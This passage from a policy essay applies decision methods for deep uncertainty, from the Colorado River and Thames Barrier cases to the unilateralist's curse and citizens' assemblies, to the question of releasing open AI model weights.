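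The downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada) wanted to keep Lake Mead, one of the two main reservoirs, above 1,000 feet. The analysts found that this goal was in danger if the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year, the amount the states had divided among themselves in 1922, and there was also an eight-year drought with average flows below 13 million. People could see the problem without agreeing on how likely these conditions were, and the historical record already included them.

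The study then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation. Every year, a simulated manager checked both main reservoirs and the previous five years' flow, and started the next measure on the list when they fell below set levels. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. In 2015 Evan Bloom extended the analysis and found that all these measures together would probably not be enough if the chance of a severe decline was about 30% or more.

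The states went ahead with some of the measures that looked sensible in most futures, but they never agreed on how to share a much smaller river. Snider (2026), in *The West’s moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River*, reports that flows have fallen by 20% over the past quarter-century and that the states' talks on new long-term rules failed. On 21 August 2026 the federal government issued a ten-year framework with operating rules for only the first two years. By then the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Von Kaenel (2026), in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows*, reports that the immediate cuts fell on the downstream states and may lead to a legal fight.

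The analysis identified the danger well over a decade early, but it could not settle whether Arizona's cities or Colorado's ranches should get less water. It may still have helped the talks, since nobody knows how they would have gone without it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, recommends the method for wicked problems because searching for better predictions can be counterproductive. The river's history suggests that the method is much better at handling the uncertainty in such problems than at resolving the conflict.

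Robust decision making answers the objection about trial and error by simulating the errors on a computer, so its results are only as good as the model it uses. The bureau had long records of the river's flow and knew how its dams worked, but nobody has a comparable model of how criminals respond to a release of weights. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) nevertheless recommends the method for AI. It argues that companies' own safety policies control each company's releases well but adapt poorly when their assumptions fail elsewhere. Even if the attack figures used in stress tests were guesses, the tests could expose such assumptions, for example that competitors will also hold back.

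### Plans with preset triggers

People can also agree beforehand on a schedule for updating a plan. One example is London's flood plan, which covers the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, and the walls and banks of the estuary. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that officials check sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators every five years, and update the plan every ten. They don't have to choose a new barrier now, but they must keep the possible sites available.

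The first full update brought the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor forward from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. In 2012 two options for the barrier looked best, but the agency now finds the costs and benefits of all the options much closer, so it is keeping them all open. The agency published another monitoring review in August 2026, and the Financial Times reported that month that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned.

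An adaptive plan replaces one large gamble with a series of smaller decisions, so people can learn from experience. It works only if warning signs appear early enough for people to respond. London has decades of notice of rising seas, and engineers can still raise a wall that turns out too low, but nobody can correct a release of model weights in that way.

A trigger for restricting open weights should therefore depend on something officials can see before release. Closed models could provide this warning, because open models have recently matched their hacking skills about four to seven months later. A government might decide in advance that once a closed model can reliably build complete attacks, developers must delay open models of equal ability until hospitals are installing urgent patches within a week. Hospitals would have only a few months to prepare, and the rule would fail if an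 open model reached that ability first. But the rule would not rely on a single forecast of AI progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls avoiding such reliance essential for public policy.

Preset triggers also make it harder for a developer or a minister to redefine the danger when a decision becomes inconvenient. But the parties can still break these commitments under pressure. They also have to agree on the triggers, which is easier while nobody knows whose model will set one off.

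### Changing the payoffs

People can try to change the table instead of choosing within it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which is speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them, so that the protection arrives first. For software, this could mean paying for automatic patches and replacing old hospital systems. For biology, it could mean better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production.

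Suppose a patching programme reduces the losses under attack to 120 for open release, 30 for graded release and 10 for withholding, and leaves the gains unchanged. By expected value, open release then beats graded release when p is above 0.69, down from 0.88, and graded release beats withholding when p is above 0.25, down from 0.57. Before subtracting its cost, the programme is worth 25 to someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that defence has the advantage, and 28 to someone who thinks the chance is 90%. They would have disagreed about the release, but both should support the programme if it costs less than 25.

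This is the approach's main attraction under deep uncertainty. The main difficulty is telling protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Models that find software flaws, for example, are both. Giving defenders such a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives them a head start without requiring anyone to classify the technology as good or bad. But the head start helps only if defenders repair flaws faster than competitors develop comparable models.

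Repairs are also hard to fund. A company that sells a capable model earns revenue from it, but a repaired free library benefits everyone who uses it, so each user has a reason to let somebody else pay for the repairs. Governments can fund the work, but they may also use that funding as an excuse to permit a release before the repairs are done. In the example, the lower thresholds apply only once the patches are running.

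People can try defensive programmes on a small scale, which gives them a practical advantage over the release of weights. A health service could install automatic patching in half of a group of similar hospitals, compare the number of break-ins after a year, and remove the software if it disrupted care.

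## Who should decide when many can publish

Rules for deciding under deep uncertainty assume a single decision-maker. But several AI developers may be able to publish models with much the same ability at about the same time, and the one most willing to publish then decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful releases even when every developer cares only about the common good.

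### How the most optimistic judgement wins

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers could each publish one like it. Each judges the matter honestly but has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With thirty developers, that chance rises to 79%. In general, if each of N developers errs with probability p, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Commercial interest makes this worse. If the hope of profit raises each developer's chance of error to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten publishes is 65%.

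When a release would be beneficial, having many developers does no harm, because at least one of them will almost certainly recognize the benefit. The unilateralist's curse matters most when nobody can undo the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

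The remedy that needs the least cooperation comes from auctions. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a developer about to publish should ask what the release would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple model where the true values of possible releases and the developers' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should publish if its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

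Developers who can communicate have simpler options. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the chance of error back down to 5%. A majority vote among eleven developers would reduce it to about six in a million, because at least six would have to make the same mistake. If any of the eleven could publish alone, the chance would be 43%.

Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. It probably helped that no big company yet depended on the technique.

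A vote among those able to publish has its own bias. It leaves out developers who didn't build the model because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone else the release would affect. It also binds only those who accept it, as was true of the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981 and the reported pause of 2026.

### Vetoes and shared errors

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one party can block a release. Suppose a model that translates medical advice would do far more good than harm, but ten bodies must consent to its publication, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 40%. Giving more reviewers a veto makes decisions more restrictive, which is an improvement only if too many harmful releases were getting through.

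Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more firmly.

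In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. He also thinks smaller companies have less need to worry, because governments can more easily remove their products through regulation afterwards. That reasoning fails for open weights, because a small company's published model is as hard to recall as a large one's.

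These figures assume that developers err independently, which is unrealistic. Suppose each developer errs 5% of the time, but four of those five percentage points come from a flawed safety test they all use. Ten developers then have about a 14% chance of a mistaken release instead of 40%. But a majority vote's chance of error rises from six in a million to about 4%, because everyone votes the wrong way whenever the shared test fails. The vote is then only slightly safer than one developer deciding alone.

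AI experts may well share errors of this kind. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems, while ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and tangible harms. Of these papers, 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Specialised papers need not discuss neighbouring fields, so this is weak evidence of hostility. But a board drawn from only one field could easily miss what researchers in the other would notice.

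### Six possible deciders

Somebody still has to hold the vote or make the decision, and the people who know most about a model tend to have the most to gain from publishing it.

| Who decides | What they know | What may bias them | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The work itself, but often little about attackers | Credit for publishing first | Employer and colleagues, usually afterwards |
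| Laboratory or company | Its own tests and unreleased models | Revenue and fear of rivals | Owners, customers and courts |
| Journal or conference | The manuscript and its reviewers' opinions | Prestige from important papers | The publisher or scientific society behind it |
| Expert board | Specialist knowledge, sometimes secret briefings | Members' ties to their field | The officials who appointed it |
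| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | A narrow mandate and fear of blame | Legislature and courts |
| International agency | What member governments report | Members' national interests | Those governments, and hardly the public |

Individual researchers may have to judge matters far outside their expertise. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, its American successor. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

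A laboratory has more people to catch one person's mistake, and it can run tests that outsiders cannot. But Paskov and colleagues found that many laboratories don't run these tests for open-weight models.

Journal editors have less at stake in a result than its authors do. In 2003, after two studies that some thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the unilateralist's curse even without legal force, but they cite no figures on what the screening caught. Editors have much less influence over AI models, because developers can post the weights online without an editor's approval.

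Expert boards know more about the risks, but their advice can be unstable. The board that considered the H5N1 papers reversed its unanimous recommendation within four months, which could mean that it had learned something or that it had given in to pressure.

Regulators have legal power but may consider only the part of a problem they are responsible for. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how many people would die from arsenic emitted by a smelter in Tacoma, Washington. Roberts (2000) recounts in *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution* that local people found that the agency's model relied on false assumptions about the terrain. The agency had also ignored the jobs at stake because its mandate was the environment.

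An international body could in principle bind developers in several countries, but governments rarely let one overrule them. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution, and in the council's early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. A similar veto over model releases would let one government hold back a rival's companies.

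None of the six combines good information, little to gain and clear accountability, so it makes sense to divide the work. Developers can supply the model, outsiders can test it, and an authority that answers to the courts can decide by a fixed date. *A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* argues that many overlapping decision-making centres produce better knowledge and incentives than one central authority. This is a good reason to have several independent testers, who are less likely to make the same errors, but not to let any of several bodies release the same model, because that is how the curse arises.

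### Choices that no technical standard settles

Better tests reduce factual errors, but people would still disagree about which harms matter and who should bear them. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means for an AI system, because the word is vague in the way that "heap" is. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, the sand eventually stops being a heap, but nobody can say at which grain.

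Dobbe and colleagues describe three responses to this vagueness and consider each incomplete. Some engineers assume that an exact boundary exists and try to find it by learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Some critics think values differ too deeply for any single scheme, and defend the right to reject a system outright. Others think the boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it, and write standards for fairness or safety, though engineers and the public may mean different things by those words.

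The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a hard choice as one between two options that matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. The choice between a clinic's access to a free model and a hospital's protection from break-ins may be hard in this sense. Testers could check a model against a 3% limit on successful break-ins, but whoever chose 3% has already decided how much danger the hospital must accept for the clinic's sake.

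Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create channels for dissent at every stage, and to keep the option of not building a system if people still disagree. Once a system is running, people should be able to leave it or get it changed. With open weights they often can do neither. A patient whose hospital is attacked never chose to use the attacker's model, and the developer can no longer change that copy. Dissent is therefore most useful before publication. But it is unclear how much dissent should stop a project. If one group's objection were enough, the problem of the veto would return.

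### Authority, competition and collaboration

Roberts describes three strategies for problems whose definition and solution are both disputed, and the choice among them depends on who has power. If a few people hold it, they can use authority, deciding the matter while everyone else agrees to comply. If power is spread out and contested, people compete to impose their own definition of the problem. If it is spread out but uncontested, they can collaborate.

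Giving the decision to an authority is quick, and it can work when people accept that authority. The US Congress could not agree on which military bases to close, so it gave the task to a commission, and bases did close. The main risk is that the experts get the problem wrong, as they did in Tacoma.

Competition encourages new ideas and keeps any one group from holding power permanently, but it can end in deadlock. In California, rival groups fought for years over plans to dredge the Port of Oakland for larger ships, at enormous cost in lawsuits and reviews. Los Angeles set up a forum of agencies and cities to plan its port's expansion, and took business that Oakland could not handle.

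Roberts's main example of collaboration had mixed results. In the late 1990s the UN tried to coordinate the many organisations sending aid to Afghanistan during its civil war. More than 80 people from UN agencies, donor countries, charities and the Red Cross movement met in Islamabad, listed 247 issues and chose 14 to work on. A team of specialists, some of whom had not attended, then tried to turn the results into a strategy. They could not agree on its contents, and when Roberts last heard, policymakers had not approved their document. Aid workers in the field did better. They kept meeting over the next year and set up a joint board to oversee regional programmes.

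The organisations in Islamabad disagreed sharply about some things, such as whether aid should depend on the Taliban's treatment of women, but they all wanted to deliver aid. The parties to the dispute over open weights share no such task. By Roberts's test they are competing, because many developers and governments have some power over releases and contest it. The open letters and lawsuits of 2026 fit that description.

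Roberts believes that people have to "fail into collaboration", after learning the drawbacks of the other strategies. This is worrying when the failure might be a release that nobody can reverse. Officials can also put off the choice among the three strategies. Head (2022) includes avoidance and denial among seven ways democratic governments respond to wicked problems in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*.

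### Clumsy solutions

People can settle on a policy without agreeing about values. *The Case for Clumsiness* (Thompson and Verweij, 2004) argues that people will never agree on basic premises, because these come from different ways of organising social life. It distinguishes four outlooks by how strongly a group binds its members and how far rules fix each person's role. The views on climate change below come from the paper, and the views on open weights are added as illustrations.

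| Outlook | On climate change | On open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Rich countries' overconsumption is wrecking a fragile planet | A few companies should not control a tool that everyone needs |
| Hierarchical | Governments need a global treaty based on expert advice | Experts should set limits and license the strongest models |
| Individualist | Markets and new technology will cope | Developers should publish and let users find out what works |
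| Fatalist | Nothing anyone does will help | Somebody will leak the model anyway |

Thompson and Verweij argue that each outlook needs the others. Markets need an authority to enforce contracts, for example, and authorities tend towards corruption and tunnel vision unless critics watch them. In *Clumsy solutions for a complex world* (2006), Verweij and several co-authors therefore called for "clumsy solutions", policies that combine all the opposing views.

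A clumsy policy on open weights might let developers publish most models freely but require outside tests for the strongest. It might also pay for clinics and universities to use the models that stay closed, and help hospitals prepare for leaks. Giving each side something it cares about is harder when the decision concerns a single model, because publication can't be undone.

The theory's best-known application is to climate policy. Thompson and Verweij saw the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding national targets, as a product of hierarchical thinking. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Verweij (2022), in *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, reviews seven predictions drawn from the theory, including ones about Kyoto, cheap renewable energy and a non-binding global treaty, and finds that they have held up. Verweij helped to develop the theory, so this is not an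 independent check. Solar power became cheap through both government support and commercial competition, as the theory would suggest. But global emissions kept rising for years after the 2015 Paris Agreement, which let countries set their own targets, so a clumsy solution can still be inadequate.

### Public deliberation and its critics

Someone has to bring people with rival outlooks together. *Messy institutions for wicked problems* (Ney and Verweij, 2015) examines how to organise discussions that could produce clumsy solutions. One approach is a citizens' assembly, in which a government selects people by lot, gives them evidence and time to consider it, and asks for recommendations.

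An Irish assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017. In its final votes, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly seems to have helped politicians face a question they had long avoided, though public opinion might have led to the same result without it.

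A French assembly on climate change was less successful. Its 150 citizens met between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. The government could choose which proposals to keep, whereas in Ireland voters made the final decision. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

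Critics object that calls for deliberation favour delay. Both assemblies took at least five months, about as long as open models have recently needed to match the hacking skills of closed ones. If developers may publish in the meantime, the citizens could finish too late to affect the release. If developers have to wait, opponents can delay a release by asking for more meetings. Assemblies are therefore a poor way to judge individual models. They could be more useful for settling general questions in advance, such as how much extra danger to hospitals is acceptable in return for wider access.

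Deliberation may also favour the best-organised groups. Pesch and Vermaas (2020) note in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that protest movements today often have no permanent organisation or spokesperson, so officials can hardly invite them to a meeting. Nvidia can send lawyers and engineers to every hearing on open weights, while a small clinic probably has no one to spare. Selecting citizens by lot reduces this advantage, but somebody still chooses the question and the expert witnesses.

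Requiring consensus also biases which problems get addressed. *Confronting Wicked Problems in the Metropolis* (Carr and Never, 2013) argues that voluntary cooperation in American metropolitan regions works only where people already largely agree, so it tends to deal with the problems that cause the least conflict. An AI forum that needed everyone's consent might likewise agree on how to report security flaws but never address whether model weights should be published.

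Pesch and Vermaas accept that any decision will disappoint some people. They advise officials to treat opposition as a chance to learn which values they have neglected, and to take responsibility for the outcome. They also warn that officials can avoid that responsibility by calling a policy an experiment, even though it affects real people. The same warning applies to a developer that calls releasing model weights an experiment.
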